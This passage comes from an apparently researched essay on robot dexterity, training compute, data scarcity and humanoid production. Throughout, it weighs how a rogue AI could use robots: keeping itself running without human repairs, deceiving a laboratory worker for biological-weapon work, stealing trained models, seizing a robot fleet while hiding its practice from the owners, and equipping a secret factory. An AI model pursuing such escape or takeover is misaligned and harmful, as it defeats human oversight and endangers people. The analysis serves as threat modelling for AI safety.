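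Holson then published 15 harder challenges (Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*). Some require quick reactions, such as catching a thrown egg. Others require fingers that move separately, such as sorting playing cards while holding them or finding page 67 in a paperback without putting it down. Another is to hammer a nail flush with the wood. As of August 2026, his page listed no winners. That may be because companies hadn't entered, but the nail contest in Beijing that month suggests that hammering, at least, was still difficult.

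### Dexterity for harm and for upkeep

Many ways of doing harm need only coarse force or movement. A van can run people over without hands, and an armed drone only has to reach its target. A humanoid can block a doorway or knock over equipment even if its hand placement is off by several centimetres. Causing damage is usually easier than repairing it, because an object can break in many ways but works only when its parts are in the right places. A robot could disable a server by pulling out almost any cable, but to repair one it would have to find the faulty part, remove it without damaging anything else and fit the replacement correctly.

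Laboratory work is an important exception. Making a biological weapon could require someone to open small tubes, measure tiny amounts of liquid and avoid contaminating samples. Specialised machines can already move liquids between standard containers, but people often load them and clear jams. In the simulated tests described earlier, even the best specialised robot model often failed to insert tubes. For now, an AI would probably find it easier to deceive a laboratory worker than to replace one with a robot.

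Keeping machinery running requires dexterous hands more often. Some of the work is simple, such as carrying supplies or swapping modules that slide out. The hardest jobs combine soft materials, tight spaces and poor visibility. For example, a robot might have to thread a flexible cable through a cabinet or find a connector behind a panel by feel. Cotra and Lee discuss upkeep on a larger scale, and Lee points to workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them.

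An AI could survive without some of these repairs if it had enough spare equipment. Suppose it runs on 1,000 servers, 5% of them fail each year, and its robots can repair nine out of ten failures. It would lose five servers a year, which it could tolerate for decades. But if all the servers shared one cooling pump, a broken seal inside the pump that the robots couldn't reach could stop every server. Poor robot hands would therefore most threaten the AI's survival where a part was hard to reach and had no backup.

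Robots could become useful for attacks before they can do this kind of maintenance. Until they can, an AI would still need some people to do the most delicate repairs to keep it running.

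## Whether computing power or real-world data limits robot learning

Robots cannot take over delicate repairs until someone has trained them. Training takes computing power and recordings of what happens when a hand or gripper moves things. A rogue AI could rent or steal computing power over the internet. New recordings are harder to get, because a person or robot usually has to physically act out every minute of them.

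### How much computing power robot models use

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had handled objects with a real robot. The largest typically used about 1% as much as frontier models. This figure compares two trend lines in August 2025, and individual robot models of that year were often further behind:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
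| π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Cosmos-Predict1, adapted for robot control | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

One reason for the difference is Google's PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 system that used a large, already trained language model to choose a robot's actions. Epoch AI counted the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the language model, which raised the trend line for robots.

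For every model, Epoch AI counts the computing power used in all the training that shaped any parameter affecting what the robot does, including training on text and images. The part used for training that involves robots is usually much smaller than the total. Epoch AI separated out that part for ten models, and the largest figure was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T N1.5.

Many research models take even less computing power to train. *LAP* (2026) trained a robot model with three billion parameters for about 50 hours on 64 of Google's AI chips. If each chip performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the training used no more than 64 × 10¹⁵ × 180,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. *EgoWAM* (2026) trained most versions of its model on a single graphics processor in about two days per task.

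Epoch AI's data end in mid-2025, but more recent models used a similar amount of computing power. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of world models trained at Meta with up to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, about as much as the robot-specific training of GR00T N1.5 used more than a year earlier.

By another measure, the gap in training compute has closed. GPT-6 Astra has controlled a real robot arm, so under Epoch AI's rule all of its training compute would count, making a frontier model the largest manipulation model. Yet Astra failed every time it tried to insert tubes, while much smaller specialised models often succeeded. On this task, Astra's greater training compute did not make up for whatever the specialised models had learned from robot data.

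### Why low use does not prove that compute is plentiful

Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from companies that also train much larger models, so Epoch AI thinks these companies had enough chips but could not find a good way to use more of them on robots. It names scarce data and hardware as possible reasons. The compute figures alone cannot show that data is scarce, so Epoch AI relies on public statements and correspondence with roboticists for that claim.

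The low figures may have other causes. A robot needs quick responses, which favours small models, and small models take less compute to train. A company may also spend more on chatbots because chatbots earn more. Some robotics teams do run short of compute, however. The Chinese company Xiaomi recorded more than 100,000 hours of data for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), but its researchers used only about 20,000 hours in their scaling experiments because of a limited compute budget.

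A more direct test is to keep the data the same and add compute. Zholus and colleagues did this with models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a certain movement. The robot then searches for the movements whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. The prediction error followed the formula

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(α − γ ln *C*),

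where *C* is the training compute and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. *E* is the error that would remain however much compute the researchers added. The largest models were already close to it, so ten times the compute would have gained them little.

But *E* also depended on the training method. It fell when the researchers finished training by having the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two, with some sharper images. This took more compute per training step, too much for them to use it from the start. Better methods can therefore make extra compute useful again, even without new data.

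The models also gained abilities in a clear order as compute rose. In simulated kitchens, they learned to move the arm to a target at around 10²⁰ FLOP and to do the same while holding something at around 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²² FLOP, which is only a fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

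Xiaomi's researchers varied both the data and the size of the model, and tested the results on real robots in unfamiliar rooms:

| Model size | Share of 20,000 hours used | Success on four household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | None | 26% |
| 5.1 billion | 12.5% | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 50% | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 100% | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 100% | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 100% | 79% |

They concluded that the amount of data was the main bottleneck, because it affected how accurately the models predicted movements more than model size did. The difference in success rates was smaller, with the last doubling of the data adding six percentage points and the last doubling of model size adding four. Both also require more compute. The experiment shows that data is valuable, but a team with a fixed dataset may still benefit from a bigger model.

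Epoch AI's trend lines imply that if data became plentiful, companies could train a robot model with about a hundred times as much compute as before without waiting for new data centres.

### How many robots a computing cluster could steer

A trained model also needs compute to run. This rough calculation assumes that the robots use a model like π0.5 and are controlled from a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Such a model does about two operations per parameter for each token it processes.

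1. Suppose the camera images and the instruction make up 1,000 tokens. Processing them with two billion parameters takes 2 × (2 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 4 × 10¹² FLOP.
2. The action expert has 300 million parameters and refines 50 targets in ten steps. This takes 2 × (3 × 10⁸) × 50 × 10 = 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
3. The total is 4.3 × 10¹² FLOP, which produces one second of movement.
4. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 30% of that in practice. The cluster then provides 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
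5. Dividing the two gives 3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4.3 × 10¹²), or about seven million robots.

The number of robots the cluster could steer depends heavily on the model's size and how often it processes the scene. Xiaomi's largest model has 8.8 billion parameters for images and language and 1.5 billion for movements, which it refines in five steps. Under the same assumptions about tokens and targets, each run takes about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP. The cluster could steer about 820,000 robots if the model ran twice a second, or about 54,000 if it ran 30 times a second.

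Published tests support the lower end of this range. The *LAP* and *EgoWAM* models each controlled a robot in real time while running on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming. Even if every robot needed its own chip, 100,000 chips at least that fast could control 100,000 robots.

Supervising robots might take more computing power than controlling their movements. Karnofsky assumed that a copy of a human-level AI would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, the same cluster could run a full-time supervisor for each of about 300,000 robots, although one supervisor could probably look after several robots.

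A rogue AI would therefore be more likely to run out of robots than chips to control them. People could still cut off a remote cluster, but some robot models can run without one. For example, NVIDIA designed its 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Nano to control robots in real time from a single workstation.

### Why there is no internet of robot actions

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes and put online. The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). People handle objects all day, but hardly anyone records their movements. A robot usually needs images matched with the movement made at each moment and, for some tasks, with the force of each contact, so video alone is usually not enough.

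Companies and laboratories therefore have to collect the data on purpose. Davison traces the growth of the largest datasets in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. In about 2023, the largest datasets that researchers used held a few tens of hours. Within months, Open X-Embodiment raised this to about 2,000 hours by combining recordings from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot. In 2025, the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours. Much of the newer data is private. When Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets, they had 6,692 hours with recorded actions.

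Factories have thousands of robots that work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data the robots produce. Most of it would not help much with robot learning anyway, because a robot that makes the same weld all day produces the same recording thousands of times.

Investment has not yet ended the data shortage. By late November 2026, investors had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots that year, but the founders of Dexory, which makes a warehouse robot, said that robotics still lagged far behind chatbots because it lacked data (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

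### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its data, size or compute grows. For a dataset of size *D*, a common form is

*L*(*D*) = (*D*꜀ / *D*)^α,

where *L* is the error on examples outside the training data, and *D*꜀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). An influential study of language models found α = 0.095, so each doubling lowered the error by about 6%. Halving the error would take about 1,500 times as much data.

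Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, made the first broad attempt to measure scaling laws for robots. They searched 327 papers and found that 13% included some test of scaling. Success generally improved with more data, larger models and more compute, and improved faster than in language models. They concluded that robots' performance, mediocre at the time, was likely to improve a great deal.

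The meta-analysis was limited by what others had published, and all of its results on compute came from one paper. It also included experiments with only three data points. A power law with an added constant has three adjustable numbers and can usually pass through any three points on a steadily flattening curve, so such a fit does not show that a power law is the right description. Later, much larger experiments are better evidence that data helps. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), for example, success rates kept rising as researchers increased the training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of real robot work.

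### Variety and repetition

A robot learns more from an hour of data if it shows something new. Sartor and Thompson describe a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who trained robots on single tasks and found that the variety of objects and places mattered more than the number of demonstrations. As the researchers added objects and places, the error fell as a power law with exponents between 0.446 and 0.844, so doubling the variety would reduce the error by 27% to 44%. This reduction isn't directly comparable to the 6% for language models because the errors measure different things. Finding twice as many kitchens is also harder than downloading twice as much text.

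*Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, also concludes that variety often helps more than additional recordings of the same situation. According to *Physical AI* (2026), this is because recordings of robots are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data, and even for language models, the benefit of repeating the same text diminishes rapidly after about four passes.

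Gaps in the data can also produce strange failures. Zholus and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that its developers had fine-tuned on DROID, a public dataset mostly of robots picking things up and putting them somewhere else. The robot succeeded at picking and placing in 53% of trials, but it never succeeded when asked only to lift an object, which is easier. The researchers suspect the word "lift" was too rare in the data.

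### Generalist AI's half a million hours

The company Generalist AI has tested how much a robot can learn from large amounts of real-world data. The company suggested in its November 2025 announcement that it had trained its first large model, GEN-0, on over 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects, but it later explained that the basic training used no robot data. People wore inexpensive devices that recorded their movements as they worked in homes, warehouses and factories.

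Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the error in predicting the next movement followed the power law above. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving with more data, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve. So model size, and therefore compute, can become a limit once a company has enough data.

The company's own figures suggest that robotics was still limited by data, although it declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Its computers could process 6.85 years of recordings, or about 60,000 hours, in a day of training, so they could go through the whole dataset in four and a half days. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate recording the dataset again would take 27 weeks.

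GEN-0 also gives some evidence that the quality and variety of data matter more than its volume, but the measured effect was small. When the company compared eight training datasets, the best and worst differed by less than 5% in prediction error on tasks that tested dexterity.

In April 2026, Generalist AI announced GEN-1, which it had trained on more than 500,000 hours. For each new task, the company fine-tuned the model on about one hour of data from the robot itself. The announcement gives comparable success rates for three tasks:

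| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Data alone does not explain the rise from GEN-0 to GEN-1, because the company also used more compute, better training methods and reinforcement learning. Not every task it tried reached 99%. The comparison with no pretraining is clearer, and it shows that a robot can learn a great deal from recordings of people even though a human hand and a gripper move differently.

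More pretraining can also reduce the data needed for each new job. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that had been in training for over eight months by August 2026. Given a single demonstration of a task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, it succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. With brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded in 83%. These results show that some of the work of teaching a robot can shift from individual tasks to pretraining, and a rogue AI could get the benefit of that pretraining by stealing the finished model. But the tasks were short and simple, so the results don't show that a robot could learn to repair a pump from one example.

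### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects progress to be much slower. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of robot data and took many teams nearly a year to record. At that rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much training data as ChatGPT had.

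In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg describes the 100,000 years as the time needed to read text alone, but he does not specify how many hours a day the person reads. Someone who never stopped would read for 876 million hours. At 250 words a minute, that is about 13 trillion words, which fits the size of recent training datasets. Someone who read for 2,000 hours a year, like an office worker, would read for only 200 million hours and cover three trillion words. Reading without a break is therefore the more plausible interpretation.

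The forecast assumes that nobody will record data faster, and companies soon did. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people to record data for 2,000 hours a year each. They produce two million hours a year, so they could match GEN-0's 270,000 hours in 0.135 years, or about seven weeks. Working robots could record far more. A fleet of 40,000 robots that each worked 20 hours a day would produce

40,000 × 20 × 365 = 292 million hours a year.

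Each method would take a very different time to reach 876 million hours:

| Source of data | Hours a year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's 2025 rate | 8,760 | 100,000 years |
| Generalist AI, November 2025 | 520,000 | About 1,700 years |
| 1,000 people recording full-time | 2 million | About 440 years |
| 40,000 working robots | 292 million | 3 years |

The number of hours is also a poor guide to what robots need. Goldberg thinks they will need more data than language models because physical skills are more complicated. But most robot models start with what they learned from text and images, and an hour of video and movement contains different information from an hour of reading. GEN-1 reached 99% on some simple tasks with less than a thousandth of 876 million hours. Nobody knows how much data a robot would need to become as versatile as a person. The last row is optimistic because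 40,000 robots doing the same job would mostly record the same thing.

### Recording people instead of robots

Companies have responded to the data shortage in different ways. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind start from models trained on images and text, while 1X starts from generated video, SkildAI from simulation, and Generalist AI from real interactions.

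Teleoperation gives the most directly useful data, because it records a robot's own movements and camera footage. But it is slow, since eight hours of work produce at most eight hours of data. Every operator also needs a robot, and operators tend to repeat a small number of tasks in the same few places.

Xiaomi avoided part of this cost by giving people handheld grippers with cameras, which they could take into homes, offices and factories. An AI model then labelled over 100,000 hours of these recordings in about two weeks by describing what happened in each clip. Xiaomi still added about 10,000 hours of recordings, mostly from real robots, so that its robot model could learn to control the robots' arms and follow ordinary instructions.

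Ordinary video is more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including many videos of people cooking or folding laundry. But exact three-dimensional movements are hard to work out from a flat picture, and video does not record force or touch. Researchers get better results from video filmed from the worker's viewpoint and labelled with hand positions. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 50,000 hours of such video and no robot data. After further training on robot data, the model succeeded in 92% of trials on a standard set of tasks when the test scenes were as tidy as those in training, but in only 69% when the scenes varied.

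Karl Pertsch, an organiser of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that human data is not "a silver bullet" and that precise control will still require a lot of robot data. GEN-1 suggests that an hour of robot data can be enough for a simple, repetitive task, but it is weaker evidence about tasks in which the robot must feel a part it cannot see.

This method could help an AI that already directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and motion sensors so that an AI can advise them. The same recordings could train the robots that replace the workers.

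### Where simulation works and where it fails

Simulated robots can practise faster than real ones and never break anything. Goldberg says training in simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It has been much less reliable for handling objects, because success can depend on details that are hard to measure, such as tiny variations in a surface or the way a rubber fingertip bends.

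Even a small error in a simulation can make a robot fail at a real task. Suppose a robot learns in simulation to hold a 300-gram glass between two fingers. If the simulated coefficient of friction is 0.5, pressing with 2.9 newtons per finger is just enough. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each finger has to press with 3.7 newtons, so a robot that still presses with 2.9 drops the glass. The robot can learn the wrong force even from a simulation that looks perfect on a screen. Developers can vary the friction during training so that the robot learns to press harder than the minimum, but too large a margin will crush fragile objects.

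Simulation is improving. NVIDIA reported in November 2026 that researchers were using it to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts (Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*). Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, predicts that robots will follow the path of language models, first imitating huge numbers of recordings and then improving through reinforcement learning in simulations based on real places (Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*).

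GEN-1.5 offers another way to use simulation. Its basic training included no simulated data, but when researchers gave it a demonstration recorded in a simulator, it could do some of the same tasks with a real robot. The simulation only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned from real recordings how objects behave. A rogue AI could therefore produce some demonstrations itself, without a person or a spare robot.

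Simulation works best for teaching robots to fly and walk, which is enough for many kinds of attack. A shortage of real-world data therefore limits an AI's ability to maintain its own equipment more than its ability to attack.

### Using compute to replace data

The simplest way to get more out of a dataset is to train on it repeatedly. *Mind to Hand* (2025) tested a formula for this on a robot model and found that it predicted the error closely. Each pass is worth a fixed fraction *q* of the one before, where

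*q* = e^(−1/*R*)

and *R* is a constant that depends on the data. If *R* were 5, *q* would be 0.82. Ten passes would then be worth about 4.8 passes over fresh data, and even an infinite number would be worth only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 5.5. A team with 10,000 hours could never get more out of them by repetition than it would from 55,000 different hours.

A learned world model can create new examples instead. In *RoboCurate* (2026), researchers used a video model to generate 10,000 clips of robots handling objects on a table from a starting picture and an instruction. A second model inferred the movements that would have produced each clip, and the researchers then filtered the results. World models can also show events that are dangerous or expensive to stage, such as collisions between robots, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026).

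Training a world model to supply data can take more compute than training the robot model. The largest of the Cosmos world models that supplied data for NVIDIA's original GR00T N1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, over 20 times the total for GR00T N1. Epoch AI doesn't count this compute in a robot model's total, so its figures understate how much compute robotics already uses.

A world model also has to learn from real recordings. It can combine familiar objects and movements in new ways but may get the contact between objects wrong. Zholus and colleagues found that their smaller models blurred the moment when a gripper touched an object, while larger ones showed it more clearly. More compute can help a model extract information that is already in the data, but if no recording shows how a worn seal behaves when a robot pulls it, even a larger model can't reliably predict what will happen.

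A highly capable AI might find better ways than human researchers have to use computing power in place of real-world data, which would let robots improve faster than companies can collect data. It would still have to check its guesses against reality, but a few well-chosen experiments might replace thousands of hours of routine recordings.

### Robots that learn from their own work

Goldberg's preferred solution is for a company to sell robots that do one useful job and collect data as they work. Engineers can make the first versions reliable enough by combining AI with conventional programs for planning and control. The data then improves the robots, which lets the company sell more of them and move on to related jobs.

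Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has done this with machines that sort packages. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. The company then used what it had learned to develop a machine that stacks packages. The robots still dropped a package a few times an hour, and people helped them when necessary. Waymo improves its self-driving cars in a similar way.

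Pertsch expects the cost of data to fall rapidly once customers pay for the work robots do while recording it. But a robot has to be useful enough for someone to buy before it can start collecting data this way. Its first jobs are also likely to be repetitive, so the fleet may record millions of hours of work with parcels and very little with broken machinery.

A rogue AI could benefit from this process in two ways. If it stole a company's trained model, it would get the value of the data without recording any. If it took over a working fleet, it could also choose what the robots practised and collect the recordings it lacked. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would produce 20,000 hours of new data every day. But practice on this scale would be hard to hide from the owners, and the robots would break some machines while learning to repair them.

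## How many humanoid robots exist and how fast more could be made

A rogue AI can use only as many robots as have been built. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), and shipped more than twice as many in the first nine months of 2026. Humanoids are still rare compared with other robots. For 2025, Denain and Rivière also estimate 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 industrial arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners.

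### Why the counts differ

Estimates of how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely:

- Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, as reported in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).
- Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 (Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026)).
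- IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.
- A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more humanoid robots in the third quarter, bringing its total for the year above 38,000 (Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026)).

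Part of the gap may come from robots that their makers keep. The bank Morgan Stanley, for example, counts only sales to outside customers in its forecast for China and excludes prototypes, trials and internal use, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). If a company built 300 robots a week for its own laboratories, it would make 3,900 in a quarter, and a count of outside sales would include none of them.

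The counts may also use different definitions of a humanoid. Counterpoint includes two-armed robots on wheels from the Chinese company Galbot, and more than 7,000 robots from Unitree, mostly from the child-sized G1 series. Counting only adult-sized robots with two legs would give a much lower number.

Probably around 60,000 humanoid robots exist. Denain and Rivière estimate that production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, which implies that about 4,000 were made in 2024 and 1,000 in 2023. Adding the 16,000 from 2025 and the 38,000 from 2026 gives 59,000 by the end of September, including any that have since broken.

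Almost all humanoid robots come from China. Smart Analytics Global put the Chinese share of shipments in the first half of 2026 above 97%, and IDC put it at 95%. Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, together shipped about three quarters of Counterpoint's total. The American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026).

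### What buyers use them for

Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the recording of training data accounted for more than 60% of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19% went to jobs such as guiding visitors and serving in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, so only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped went to industrial work.

TechNode reports that Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses above 70%, a very different figure from Counterpoint's. The two may be compatible, because renting out dancing robots is also a commercial use. An earlier assessment by IDC (2026) supports Counterpoint's picture, finding that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

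Demand from theatres and laboratories makes the growth rate hard to interpret. Only a limited number of them want a humanoid, and a robot that dances for ten minutes is enough for a theatre but not for a factory, which needs one that works all day. Denain and Rivière therefore call the six-month doubling time "probably anomalous".

### What the bodies can do

As the Beijing games suggested, humanoids are much better athletes than workers. Ken Goldberg says in Nautilus' *Are humanoid robots the end of human work* that they can run a half marathon faster than a person. But a race lasts only about an hour on a known course, while a job requires a robot to lift things and keep its balance for months.

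Battery life is one obstacle. Many humanoids ran for only four to five hours per charge in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Fast Growth of Humanoid Robots in the Automotive & Logistics Industry*, based on research by the firm IDTechEx, says that limited battery life leaves humanoids out of action more than half the time. To work 20 hours a day on five-hour batteries, a robot would have to recharge four times a day, in an hour each time. Swapping batteries would be faster, but a person or machine would have to do it.

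The same article describes payloads as small. A heavy load strains the motors and gears and shifts the robot's centre of mass, which makes it harder to balance. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its posture, so it can fall if it loses power or misplaces a foot. An adult-sized robot weighing 80 kilograms, with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor, would release about 700 joules in a fall, enough to injure a person or break its own arm. A wheeled base avoids most of this risk but cannot climb stairs.

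Wear may be the most serious weakness. On an earnings call in October 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla still had to make sure its Optimus humanoid did not wear out after a month of use (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He was describing a problem to solve, not a measured lifetime. But to illustrate what poor durability would mean, if 40,000 robots each broke down once a month on average, somebody would have to repair about 1,300 a day.

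Durability would also affect how long a rogue AI could keep a fleet going after people stopped helping it. Suppose that each robot has the same chance of failing every day, that it lasts *T* days on average and that nobody repairs it. After *t* days, the fraction still working is

e^(−*t*/*T*).

About 2,000 of the 40,000 robots would still work after 90 days if *T* = 30, and about 31,000 if *T* = 365. The robots might repair one another, but *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay that predicts AI will automate most physical work, lists maintenance and repair among the hardest jobs to automate.

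Prices for humanoid robots range widely. Unitree sells the G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell the full-sized Optimus for $20,000, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). IDTechEx found that humanoids for factories often cost more than $100,000. A good hand can cost as much as a whole robot. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* gives an example priced at €110,000.

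### How much work 40,000 robots could do

Counterpoint's total for the first nine months of 2026 is close to 40,000 robots. If each worked 20 hours a day at one third of human speed, they would do as much as

40,000 × (20 ÷ 8) × (1 ÷ 3) ≈ 33,000

people on eight-hour shifts. This figure is close to a best case, because it ignores long charging times, breakdowns and jobs the robots cannot do. More realistic assumptions reduce it quickly:

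| Assumption | Equivalent number of workers |
|---|---|
| 20 hours a day at one third of human speed | 33,000 |
| Only 12 hours a day, because of charging | 20,000 |
| One robot in ten also under repair | 18,000 |
| Only the 18% sold for factories and warehouses | 3,200 |

At one tenth of human speed, the slow end of the range for handling objects, even the first row would fall to 10,000.

The last row may understate what a rogue AI could do, since it could give new jobs to robots that people had bought for shows. But a child-sized dancing robot may not have the reach, strength or hands for those jobs. The robots are also scattered among thousands of owners. An AI that gathered all 40,000 in one place, and could keep them charged and repaired, would have enough labour to staff a few large car factories, but not to replace the workforce of even a small country.

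### Which parts would run out first

A humanoid contains many of the same materials as a car, but it needs unusually precise joints. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, or torque, while a shoulder has to move slowly with a lot. A *reducer* is a set of gears that trades speed for torque. To hold a 10-kilogram box 60 centimetres from its shoulder, a robot needs a torque of

10 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 59 newton-metres,

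plus whatever it needs to hold up the arm. A small motor that produces one newton-metre can manage this with a reducer that slows it down 80 times and loses a quarter of the force to friction, since 1 × 80 × 0.75 = 60.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. To find which parts would limit production, they divide the world's annual output of each part by the number in one robot. If *S*ᵢ is the supply of part *i* and each robot needs *n*ᵢ of them, manufacturers can make no more robots a year than the smallest value of

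*S*ᵢ ÷ *n*ᵢ.

For example, the world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thigh. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids. Several other parts would run out soon afterwards:

| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
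| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These limits assume that every part goes into a humanoid. Industrial arms and other machines also need reducers, so the real limits are lower.

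In the third quarter of 2026, companies shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year. They could therefore double production almost three times before they reached the limit for reducers. At one doubling every nine months, that would take a little over two years, which is long enough for suppliers to expand. Reducers require tolerances of micrometres but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could at least quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. Japanese companies have long dominated reducer production, but Chinese rivals are investing heavily and accept lower profits. The Chinese factories are also close to the companies that assemble the robots, so they can change a design faster.

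Better hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière estimate that the latest Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, while the German car supplier Schaeffler counts about 28 in an entire humanoid, according to WardsAuto. Denain and Rivière also estimate that demand for reducers could triple or more if many companies adopted such complex hands. Finger joints also need tiny reducers, which existing factories may not be equipped to make.

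Batteries and cameras are plentiful. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives Optimus's power use as 0.3 kilowatts, so each robot would need 1.5 kilowatt-hours to run for five hours. A million such robots would need 1.5 million kilowatt-hours of batteries, less than a thousandth of the two billion that factories make each year. Chips can still cause delays if a robot depends on a particular one. Tesla, for example, plans to put its new AI5 chip in Optimus from about April 2027.

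Motors also need strong magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, it began to require export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them, and Musk said later that month that the rules were affecting Optimus. The controls mainly slow down manufacturers outside China. Chinese companies already make almost all humanoids and can buy magnets at home, so the controls affect where robots are made more than how many could be made. They would also make it harder for a rogue AI to equip a secret factory outside China, since exporters must tell the authorities who the customer is.

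### Factories and workers

An assembly plant takes less time to build than a new supply chain. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid factory in China could take six to nine months to build if money were not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can save time in the West. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

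To estimate how much factory space robots need, Denain and Rivière use a plant in Oregon where Agility Robotics makes its humanoid, Digit. The plant has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of this target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. Ten million robots a year would then require

10 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet,

about 20 times the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. They estimate that this would take 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

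The estimate depends on a target that Agility is far from reaching. The plant makes 150 to 500 robots a year, at most 0.007 per square foot. The estimated number of workers may also be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at the plant, and the same ratio would give nearly 800,000 workers for ten million robots. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot, as with car plants, but nobody has run a humanoid factory on that scale.

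### Tesla's targets and what it has built

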